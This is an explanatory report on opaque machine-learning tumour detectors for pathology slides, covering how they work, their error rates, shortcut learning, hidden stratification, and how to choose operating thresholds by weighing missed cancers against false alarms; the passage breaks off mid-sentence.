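# Opaque machine-learning systems in cancer screening and the problem of knowing when they fail

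## How a tissue-scan cancer detector works and what is hidden about it

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin slices of stained tissue through a microscope. Many laboratories now also scan those slices, and developers have trained machine-learning systems to search the scans for tumour. Such a detector takes a whole-slide image (a high-resolution scan of one glass slide) and produces a score that should rise with the likelihood of cancer. In some tests these systems have matched or beaten pathologists. But nobody, including their developers, can say exactly what they respond to in the tissue, so a hospital that adopts one has trouble knowing which cancers it will miss.

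In 2019 the AMA Journal of Ethics published a fictional case about Dr A, a pathologist at a community hospital who has to check lymph nodes from a woman with breast cancer for metastases (tumours that have spread). She has read about a Google program that finds 92.4% of tumours in such tissue, against 73.2% for the human eye, and she would like her hospital to use it. Some of her colleagues hesitate because they do not know how often it would miss a cancer or raise a false alarm. In a commentary on the case, *How Should AI Be Developed, Validated, and Implemented in Patient Care?*, Anderson and Anderson (2019) replied that the developers had published figures for both kinds of error, and they favoured using the program.

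The colleagues still have reason to worry after that answer. *Detecting Cancer Metastases on Gigapixel Pathology Images* (2017), by the program's developers, Liu, Gadepalli and colleagues, reports similar results on about 130 slides from two Dutch hospitals and 110 more from other patients and scanners. This is encouraging, but Dr A's laboratory cuts, stains and scans its own tissue, and she cannot tell from the published figures how often the program would err on it.

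### From tissue to score

A surgeon first takes a biopsy or, as in Dr A's case, removes the sentinel lymph nodes, the nodes that spreading cancer cells are most likely to reach. Technicians preserve the tissue, slice it thinly, lay the slices on glass and stain them. They usually use haematoxylin and eosin, which colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink.

A scanner then photographs the slide at high magnification, producing an image that can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels. Some pathologists now make the primary diagnosis from such images, and Proscia (2026), a software company, reports clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a platform for this purpose. Scanning can also miss a cancer before any model analyses the image. The review *Value of Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Lymph Node Metastases* describes a system from 2003 that found 19 of 20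 cases with small metastases. It missed the twentieth because the tumour cells lay outside the area the instrument could scan. Liu and colleagues linked their own program's errors to out-of-focus tissue and flaws in preparation. Leica Biosystems (2026), a scanner maker, has announced FDA clearance for AI-assisted quality-control software.

A scan of ten billion pixels is too large for a neural network to process in one pass, so software discards the empty glass and cuts the tissue into small square tiles. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, used tiles of 224 pixels a side, or about a ninth of a millimetre of tissue. The slides of Liu and colleagues yielded a median of 90,000 tiles each. In slides with tumour, typically about 2% of the tiles contained it, and in the most extreme slide 0.01% did.

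Each tile then goes through a pathology foundation model, a large network pre-trained on many tissue images that others reuse to build specific detectors. Pre-training needs no diagnoses because the network learns from the images alone, for instance by filling in masked parts. According to Al-Asi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Pathology Foundation Models*, the training collections now range from hundreds of thousands to millions of slides. Developers previously trained a separate network for each task, which required extensive annotation by hand. The foundation model returns a list of numbers for each tile. Of the four models that Hernandez and colleagues compared, Virchow2 returned 2,560 numbers per tile, and H-optimus-1, UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath each returned 1,536.

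The detector now has tens of thousands of such lists and needs one score. The difficulty is that the training labels often apply only to the slide as a whole. Multiple instance learning is a way of training from labels like these. It treats the slide as a bag of tiles: the bag is positive if at least one tile contains tumour and negative if none does, and the label gives no hint of which tile is responsible. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, added a component, known as attention, that learns how much each tile should count:

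$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j)}$$

$h_k$ is the list of numbers for tile $k$, $s_k$ is a relevance score that a small network computes from that list, and $a_k$ is the fraction of the total weight given to that tile. A second small network converts the weighted average $z$ into the slide score. During training, the developers adjust both small networks so that the slide scores match the known labels as closely as possible.

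Suppose a metastasis fills nine tiles out of 90,000. In a plain average, those nine would carry one ten-thousandth of the weight. With attention, they can carry most of it if the small network has learned to score them highly. Liu and colleagues had used a simpler method. Their program scored every tile for tumour and took the highest tile score as the slide's score. This required training slides on which someone had already outlined the tumours.

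Last, someone has to choose the operating threshold, the score above which the system flags a slide. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The model normally stays fixed after that. Liu told Anderson and Anderson that the program in the editors' case does not learn from its mistakes as the hospital uses it, although the case says it does. Liu added that fixed models suit health care better because their results are stable and reproducible.

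### CAMELYON16 and the systems available now

Liu and colleagues took their slides from CAMELYON16, a public competition described in *Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for detection of lymph node metastases* (Ehteshami Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues, 2017). The organisers collected 399 slides of sentinel nodes, one per patient. Teams trained their algorithms on 270 of them, and the organisers tested the entries on the other 129, of which 49 contained metastases. They judged the outputs against a reference standard of annotations that expert pathologists had checked, with an additional antibody stain for difficult or apparently normal slides.

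Twenty-three teams submitted 32 algorithms. The organisers ranked them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen slide with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen slide without. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The best algorithm reached 0.994. Eleven pathologists who reviewed the same slides in about two hours averaged 0.810, while one who took some 30 hours reached 0.966, level with the five best algorithms. The algorithms' lead was therefore mostly over pathologists working quickly. The eleven faster pathologists caught 92.9% of the slides with a metastasis over 2 mm across, but only 38.3% of the slides with nothing larger than a micrometastasis (0.2 to 2 mm).

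Detectors have since spread well beyond lymph nodes. According to Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *Leica Biosystems brings Tempus pathology products to Aperio AI Store*, the company Tempus now offers a suite of programs for prostate tissue and Paige PanCancer Detect, which uses a foundation model to look for suspicious areas across more than 40 cancer types. Both are for research use only in the Aperio store. Hernandez and colleagues mention a breast classifier already in routine clinical use, but Al-Asi and colleagues caution that most foundation models still lack prospective validation at several sites.

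### Counting the errors

A person or machine reading a slide can correctly detect cancer, correctly rule it out, miss it, or report it where there is none. The counts below are for the pathologist in CAMELYON16 who had no time limit, calculated from the percentages that Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues report.

| | Metastasis present (49 slides) | No metastasis (80 slides) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 46 true positives | 1 false positive |
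| **Called normal** | 3 false negatives | 79 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader flags, here 46 of 49, or 94%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that the reader calls normal, here 79 of 80, or 99%. The predictive values are the shares of the reader's calls that are correct. Of the 47 flagged slides, 46 had metastases, so the positive predictive value was 98%. Of the 82 slides called normal, 79 were normal, so the negative predictive value was 96%.

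Predictive values depend on the share of patients who have the disease as well as on the reader. If this pathologist read 1,000 slides, 50 of them containing metastases, she would flag about 47 of the 50 and about 12 normal slides. Her positive predictive value would drop to 80%, and her negative predictive value would rise to 99.7%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because labeling every slide normal would give a negative predictive value of 95%.

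The 92.4% that impressed Dr A is the share of individual tumours found, and does not directly measure performance on patients. Liu and colleagues obtained it at a setting that produced an average of eight false marks on each tumour-free slide. Anderson and Anderson call these false positives negligible because a slide has about 100,000 tiles. They put the rate at less than 0.0001%, but eight in 100,000 is 0.008%. A pathologist would be unlikely to agree that the false positives are negligible, since she would have to look at eight wrong marks on a typical normal slide. The human figure came from a single pathologist who made no false marks at all when marking individual tumours, so the two percentages reflect different trade-offs between finding tumours and avoiding false marks. When Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues held the best competition algorithm to one false mark per 80 normal slides,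 it found about as many tumours as that pathologist did.

AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold, so it is useful for comparing algorithms but a poor guide to how they will perform in a clinic. Hernandez and colleagues trained their detectors on one public collection of breast slides. They set a threshold to flag at least 94% of slides with atypia (abnormal growth that is not yet cancer) or worse, which gave a specificity of 48–53% in that collection. They then tested the unchanged detectors on slides from a Spanish hospital. The AUC averaged over benign, atypical and malignant slides fell only slightly, from 0.86–0.88 to 0.82–0.86. But specificity at the chosen threshold fell to 0–7%, so the system flagged nearly every benign slide, which is the situation Dr A's colleagues feared. The hospital sample was small, at 118 slides, but specificity fell in a second outside collection of 517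 cases too, to 22%.

### Who meets an error

How an error affects a patient depends on how the detector is used. As a second reader, it checks slides that a pathologist has already read in full. If it misses a tumour, her own reading still stands, and if it raises a false alarm, she looks again. As a first reader or in triage, it scans the slides before the pathologist does and marks suspicious areas or ranks the slides by urgency. She still opens every slide, but she may look less carefully at those without marks. If the detector reports normal slides automatically, nobody looks at a slide that scores below the threshold, so a patient whose cancer it misses receives a normal result.

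A program meant to help pathologists can end up doing automatic reporting without anyone deciding that it should. Dr A wants the program to pick out possible cancer cells and her team to evaluate those hits. If the team examines only the hits, nobody checks the unmarked tissue, and the hospital has in effect adopted automatic reporting.

Automatic reporting is attractive because it saves time. Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an algorithm caught every slide with metastases while setting aside 40% of the normal ones. But a perfect record on a small sample is weak support for leaving slides unread. If an algorithm had missed none of the 49 positive slides in CAMELYON16, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

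Hernandez and colleagues would let a detector flag carcinoma and rule out some benign slides on tissue like that in its training collection. The pathologist would still assess atypia and small cancers that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. They would allow neither use of the detector at a new hospital without changes and local validation. The detector classified one invasive cancer in their Spanish sample as benign with all four foundation models, although the more cautious triage threshold still caught it with three of the four in most repetitions.

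### Three meanings of "opaque"

People call a detector opaque, or a black box, for different reasons, and the remedies differ too. One reason is that the maker keeps the model, its training data or its test results secret, a problem that disclosure would solve.

A detector can also be opaque because its user lacks the skill to understand what the maker has disclosed. Anderson and Anderson want AI experts to take part when review boards decide on such programs, and their own mistake about the percentage suggests that this expertise is needed.

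Even when a detector is fully public and its users are fully trained, nobody may be able to state what the learned function responds to. Anyone with the files can print all 2,560 numbers for a tile and the weight $a_k$ that the tile received, but the 417th number, for example, need not represent enlarged nuclei or anything else in a pathology textbook. Al-Asi and colleagues observe that many models rely on abstract features that do not map cleanly onto the criteria pathologists use. Shrinking the network does not help much. Liu and colleagues cut theirs to 3% of its original size without losing accuracy, but it still had about 300,000 interacting parameters, which no one can interpret.

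Hernandez and colleagues had complete access to their detectors, but they too found a result they could not explain. When they added the data from atypical regions to benign slides, the predicted probability of cancer rose more than the predicted probability of atypia. They suspected that the slide labels were responsible, but when they retrained without the slides in question, the effect did not weaken. Two other explanations remain open.

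From here on, "opaque model" mainly means a learned model whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe, but whose way of getting from one to the other nobody can explain in terms a person could check. This report discusses secrecy again when it covers the disclosure rules.

Anderson and Anderson think that this kind of opacity matters little in cancer detection, because the cancer is either there or it is not, and patients would not care how a program found it if it found virtually all of it. That seems right for a perfect program. When a program finds 92% of tumours, however, it matters which 8% it misses. Liu and colleagues could partly answer this, since most of the tumours their model missed were small. To say more, Dr A would need to know what the model responds to.

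## Why not knowing how a model works makes its failures hard to predict

Engineers can list many of the ways a slide scanner will fail before any hospital uses it. In a method usually called failure mode and effects analysis, they go through its parts, ask how each could break, and work out what would happen to the image. A worn focusing motor would blur it, and a fading lamp would change its colours. Engineers can also estimate how often each failure will occur by testing the parts separately. The 2003 system that missed a metastasis outside its scanning area had this kind of flaw, and anyone who knew the size of the area could have predicted the miss.

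No single parameter in a detector has its own job, so an engineer cannot trace a type of missed tumour to the failure of a particular parameter. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes two kinds of opacity that such a model may have. Training opacity means that experts cannot explain how the training data produced the parameters, so they cannot predict the model's failures by studying the training slides. Inference opacity means that they cannot explain why a given input leads to a given output, so studying the finished network does not help much either.

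Because developers do not know how the model works, they have to look for failures by running it on slides with known diagnoses and counting the errors. This method is reasonable, but it finds only the failures that occur on those slides. A model can also pass the test by relying on patterns that do not hold for other slides.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease or property in question. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions were changed, it did no better than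 guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by position rather than appearance.

At least three rules would have worked on the original pictures. A network could judge the shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or check the location. Testing it on more pictures from the same source can't show which rule it uses. That requires pictures in which shape, size and location indicate different answers, and to make them, someone has to suspect the right cue beforehand. This is easy with stars and moons, but a tissue slide has billions of pixels and too many possible cues to list.

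Medical models can learn equally crude shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on those from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could guess reasonably well whether a patient had pneumonia from that hospital's pneumonia rate. A model that detects cancer in tissue could likewise learn to associate cancer with the staining of whichever laboratory supplied most of the cancer samples. Researchers have tested this possibility in experiments covered later.

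A larger training set does not necessarily help. If most cancer slides come from one laboratory, ten times as many slides from the same laboratories will contain the same link between laboratory and cancer. Once a simple cue separates the classes, the most common training objective also does little to make the network learn other features. Knowing the network's design can occasionally rule out one shortcut, but others remain possible. For example, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used location to separate the stars from the moons, because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image.

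### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models trained in the same way on the same data often have different flaws. Flaws therefore do not come only from the data, and developers cannot rely on studying one model to learn about another. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Which of these models the developers get depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the starting parameters.

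The simplest illustration that D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of roughly $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. This difference can be estimated from early case counts, but $\beta$ and $D$ can't be estimated separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give 0.2, so they fit the early counts equally well, and no amount of accuracy on those counts can show which pair is right. In the standard epidemic model that the paper uses, the first pair leads to a peak at which 30% of the population is infected at once, while the second leads to a peak below 5%.

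They then looked for the same problem in a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. On the standard test set of 3,712 images, the copies had almost equal AUCs. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from their training data, the AUCs varied more, by a margin that chance would not easily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new camera.

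The retinal result comes from a small set of images, and it does not show that any of the ten copies was unsafe. The effect is easier to see in everyday photographs, where D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one classifier. Accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Someone choosing a copy by its ordinary test score would have learned almost nothing about how accurate it would be on pixelated photographs.

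For a hospital, this means a list of known failures applies to only one trained model. If the manufacturer retrains the detector, the new version may fail on different slides even if its test score is the same. This is another argument for the fixed models that Liu prefers.

### Hidden stratification

A model's test result averages its performance over all cases with the same label, and the label "cancer" covers many kinds of case. The model can therefore perform well overall but poorly on a subgroup that nobody has labelled, a problem called hidden stratification.

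Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cancers, 20 of them of a rare form. The detector finds all 980 common cancers and misses all 20 rare ones. Its sensitivity is 98%, which most hospitals would consider excellent. Its AUC is also high, at 0.99, if the common cancers all score higher than the normal slides and the rare ones score no differently from normal slides. At a referral centre where the rare form makes up a tenth of all cancers, sensitivity would drop to 90%. A smaller test might not include the rare form at all. CAMELYON16 had 49 test slides with metastases, and a random sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing no example of a form that accounts for 2% of cancers.

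*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes milder versions of this in real systems. A network for detecting hip fractures had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but only 90.0% on subtle fractures, which are presumably the ones doctors would most want help with. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so they barely affected the average.

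Their other main example is a model that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test images for drains and found that the AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model did worst on untreated cases, which can be fatal. It was apparently using the drain as a shortcut, and the overall AUC hid this weakness because drains were as common in the test images as in the training images.

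Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried several ways of finding such subgroups. Experts can define subgroups in advance and label the test set by them, but they will miss any they do not think of. A reviewer can look through the errors for patterns, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare one. Software can also group images by the network's internal numbers and compare error rates between groups. Grouping worked fairly well for the drains, which appeared in 17% of images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. It did not usefully separate the subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

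More recent work has not removed these difficulties. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always match the patient and scan details that developers have on record. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), automatic grouping can also miss failures, because training encourages a network to disregard irrelevant variation between images. Its internal numbers may therefore not separate images by the differences in quality that cause it to fail.

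### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the developers do think of the rare form and test for it, and the detector misses none. They can still calculate how high the true miss rate might be. If the detector misses a share $p$ of such cancers, the chance that it finds all of $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

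In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If it has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. Applied to screening, the rule means that it takes 300 cases without a miss to show that the miss rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below about 0.1%.

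If the detector found all 20 rare cancers in the example, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 14% on its miss rate, so it might still miss one in seven. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 rare cancers. If the rare form makes up 2% of all cancers, the developers would have to collect about 15,000 cancers to find that many, and they would have to do this for each rare form. The cases must also be independent, so ten slides from one patient do not count as ten cases.

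These limits apply to any device, including the scanner, but the scanner's engineers have prior knowledge to draw on. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such knowledge is especially valuable when the event in question has not yet happened, and that different ways of assuming no prior knowledge can give conflicting estimates. After 20 cases without a miss, for instance, two standard versions of that assumption give expected miss rates of 4.5% and 2.4%. An engineer can replace such assumptions with what she knows about the scanner's motor and lamp. Nobody has comparable knowledge of why an opaque detector should find a rare tumour.

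The same lack of knowledge matters when the detector moves to another hospital. The bound applies only to cases drawn at random from the population that supplied the test, so it may not hold after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Some shifts are easy to correct for. If the only change is that a known rare form has become more common, the hospital can recalculate the average miss rate from the rate for each form. But if the hospital uses a stain or scanner that was absent from the test, the test included no relevant cases and cannot rule out any miss rate, even 100%.

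When people understand a device, an engineer can sometimes argue that a change makes no difference to it. The focusing motor does not depend on the brand of stain, so earlier tests of the motor remain valid when the brand changes. Nobody can make that argument for a detector without knowing whether it relies on colour. Specificity collapsed when Hernandez and colleagues moved their breast detectors to a Spanish hospital, which shows how wrong it can be to assume that a change makes no difference.

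### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted patient characteristics.

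The project also evaluated a program that learned rules a person could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The records showed how asthmatic patients fared with this care, but the project's purpose required predicting how they would fare at home. A hospital that followed the rule might have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

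Held-out test data could not have exposed the problem, because hospitals had treated the test patients in the same way and the asthma rule therefore made the predictions more accurate. Training more copies of the network would not have helped either, since any model that fitted these records well would tend to learn the pattern.

The researchers reasoned that if the rule-based program had learned the pattern, the neural network must have too. They knew of several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but decided against using it because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received more aggressive care, in which case the network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead, despite its lower AUC. It had also learned the asthma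 pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

Their suspicion about further patterns was speculative at the time, and later analysis gave it some support. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the original project. It found the asthma pattern again, and it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive treatment. (Whether readable models are a good remedy is a question for a later section.)

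### Is proven reliability enough?

The philosopher Alex John London drew a different lesson from this case in 2019. He argues that a model that ranks asthmatic patients as low-risk is right about who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) partly agrees, calling the original model correct for actuarial use but saying that it needs repair before it guides treatment. London would test each system on the specific decision it will inform and allow no other use.

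For pneumonia, a direct test would have meant sending asthmatic patients home to see how many died, and Caruana observes that collecting such data would be unethical. Cancer detection is an easier case for London, because treatment does not usually determine whether a slide contains tumour. But treatment can still leave marks in an image that a detector learns to use, as happened with the pneumothorax model.

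London also argues more broadly that doctors have always relied on things they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Experienced clinicians often cannot explain their own judgements. Explanations can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a plausible theory held that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory to be false. London concludes that hospitals should judge a system by careful tests of its accuracy, and that patients will suffer if hospitals reject a more accurate system because it is opaque.

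*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* cites the argument that clinicians routinely use MRI scans without being able to explain how the machine works, and that an AI result would likewise be only one part of their assessment. But physicists and engineers can explain how an MRI machine works, and they can work out which conditions will distort its images. There may be no one who can do the same for an opaque detector.

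Aspirin and lithium are better comparisons, since for a long time nobody could explain how they worked. But a drug's composition is the same in every hospital, and doctors had decades to learn about its effects. A detector's input changes with each laboratory's stain and scanner, and the detector itself may change with an update. To apply London's standard seriously, hospitals would have to repeat the tests after such changes. London would probably agree, since he asks for tests on several datasets, a search for the conditions that make a model inaccurate, and regular checks after adoption.

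His point about human experts is harder to answer, because pathologists cannot fully explain their judgements either, and some of their error rates are high. But their mistakes are better documented. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors* (Bahmad, Mirzabeigi and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well pathologists recognise cancer growing along nerves. They tend to miss it when the nerve is small or crushed, when the cut runs at an awkward angle, or when inflammation hides the nerve. They also mistake smooth muscle for nerve. In one study of stomach cancer, standard staining revealed growth along nerves in 38% of cases, and a double stain that marks both nerves and cancer cells revealed it in 65%.

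This record is useful because a pathologist who sees a crushed nerve can order the extra stain. It also gives reason to doubt human reliability, because the standard stain left many cases undetected. Something is known about the errors of Google's program too, since most of the tumours it missed were small. But nobody can yet give a comparable list of reasons for its misses.

Human errors are also likely to vary more between hospitals than software errors. If 100 hospitals each rely on their own pathologist, and each pathologist has an independent 2% chance of being unable to recognise a certain rare tumour, an average of two hospitals will miss it. A patient who seeks a second opinion elsewhere will probably get the right answer. If all 100 hospitals instead rely on the same detector, which has a 2% chance of the same blind spot, the average is still two, but either all the hospitals miss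 the tumour or none does. If they all miss it, a second opinion from the same software is useless. This example exaggerates the contrast, because real pathologists learn from similar textbooks and teachers and so are not fully independent. Shared software also has the advantage that the manufacturer can correct a known error everywhere at once. London similarly says that a computer system is easier to measure and improve than a clinician's judgement.

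A known error can be corrected only if someone can find its cause, which opacity can hide. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes an invented but plausible case. A triage program rates a confused 58-year-old woman as being at low risk of sepsis, and she later goes into septic shock. The program relied heavily on heart rate, which her beta-blockers had kept down. The investigators still cannot find out why it gave so little weight to her confusion, partly because the vendor refuses to disclose how the model works. A doctor who knew in advance how much the program depended on heart rate could have predicted that it would fail for patients on beta-blockers.

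In *Lost in digitalization*, Stier (2026) doubts that doctors will reliably catch such errors. He argues that AI systems are already too complex for a person to correct, and that people will often defer to the computer because they tend to trust it. He presents this as a warning and says his claims are not based on empirical evidence.

London is right that a hospital should not turn down a detector merely because nobody can explain it, because an explainable program that misses more cancers is worse for most patients. But his argument depends on demonstrated reliability, which is often missing for rare cancers and new laboratories. Dr A could try to demonstrate it herself. If her hospital saw 50 patients a year with cancer in their sentinel nodes, she would need six years of cases without a miss to show that the program misses fewer than about 1% of them, and she would still know very little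 about the rare forms.

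## Weighing a missed cancer against a false alarm

Even if Dr A's hospital collected enough slides to measure the program's error rates, someone would still have to choose the operating threshold, which sets the balance between misses and false alarms. A missed cancer is usually the worse error, but knowing this is not enough to set the threshold. If one setting misses four fewer cancers than another but produces 1,485 more false alarms, the hospital has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

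### The threshold formula

Let $p$ be the probability that a slide contains cancer, $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing the cancer and $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct calls cost nothing. Flagging the slide is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C_{FP}$. Calling it normal is a mistake with probability $p$, so the expected cost of that is $pC_{FN}$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

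$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so they need no unit. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure. A patient should then have the procedure if the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* starts instead from a threshold of 5%, which implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as harmful as treating someone unnecessarily.

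Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this idea into medicine in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. They asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their model with four utilities, or values of outcomes: $U_1$ for a treated patient who has the disease, $U_2$ for a treated patient who does not, $U_3$ for an untreated patient who has it and $U_4$ for an untreated patient who does not. Setting the expected utilities of the two decisions equal and solving for the probability gives

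$$p_t = \frac{U_4-U_2}{(U_4-U_2)+(U_1-U_3)}$$

$C_{FP}$ equals $U_4-U_2$, which is what a healthy patient loses through unnecessary treatment, and $C_{FN}$ equals $U_1-U_3$, which is what a sick patient loses by going without treatment. Assuming that correct calls cost nothing is therefore harmless, provided that each cost measures the difference between the wrong call and the right one for the same patient.

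The right threshold depends on what happens to a patient above it. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, but want to be nearly certain before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Flagging a slide is a much smaller step than either treatment. A pathologist might reasonably look at every slide with a 1% chance of cancer, but that chance is too low to justify surgery.

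### Ten thousand slides

Suppose a laboratory runs a detector on 10,000 slides, of which 100 contain cancer, and can choose between two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% |
| Cancers flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Cancers missed | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 495 | 1,980 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 4.8% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.95% | 99.99% |

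Setting A is close to what some products achieve. The review *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* gives a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 93.6% for Galen Breast, a commercial detector of invasive breast cancer.

Moving from A to B prevents four misses and adds 1,485 false alarms, so B is better only if a miss is more than about 371 times (1,485/4) as bad as a false alarm. B flags 1,489 slides that A does not, and four of these (0.27%) contain cancer. The threshold formula gives the same ratio for a 0.27% chance of cancer.

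So someone who thinks a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm should choose A, even though it misses five times as many cancers. A's errors are equivalent to 995 false alarms (5 × 100 + 495), and B's to 2,080 (1 × 100 + 1,980). If a miss is 1,000 times worse, B is the better choice, with a total of 2,980 compared with 5,495 for A.

The laboratory could also ignore the detector. If a miss is less than about five times as bad as a false alarm, flagging nothing does less harm than A. If a miss is more than 7,920 times as bad, flagging every slide does less harm than B. Anyone who believed that no number of false alarms could outweigh a miss would have to flag all 10,000 slides.

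Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin put this kind of comparison into a single figure in 2006. They called it net benefit, and *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula as

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

$TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false positives, $n$ is the number of patients (here, slides) and $p_t$ is the threshold probability. The last fraction equals $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$, so multiplying by it converts false alarms into an equivalent number of missed cancers. At a threshold of 5%, 19 false alarms cancel out one detected cancer. Setting A has a net benefit of 0.0069, or about 69 cancers per 10,000 slides after the deduction for false alarms. Setting B has a net benefit of −0.0005, slightly worse than flagging nothing. At a threshold of 0.1%, B has the higher net benefit, with 97 cancers per 10,000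 slides compared with 94.5 for A.

The formula does not determine the threshold. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to an older formula by Peirce, which assigns a profit to each true positive and a loss to each false one. The paper adds that neither can be measured in most applications. Researchers therefore tend to plot net benefit over a range of thresholds. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, for example, uses thresholds from 5% to 50% and counts a classifier as useful where it beats both treating everyone and treating no one. That range may suit treatment decisions, but setting B would never come out ahead within it, because even the 5% threshold gives a miss only 19 times the weight of a false alarm.

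Patients may also disagree with their doctors about the threshold, as *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes. A laboratory that runs a detector at one setting applies the same trade-off to every patient.

### The same detector with more cancer

The figure of 371 applies only when 1% of slides contain cancer. If $\pi$ is the share of slides with cancer, the break-even cost of a miss is

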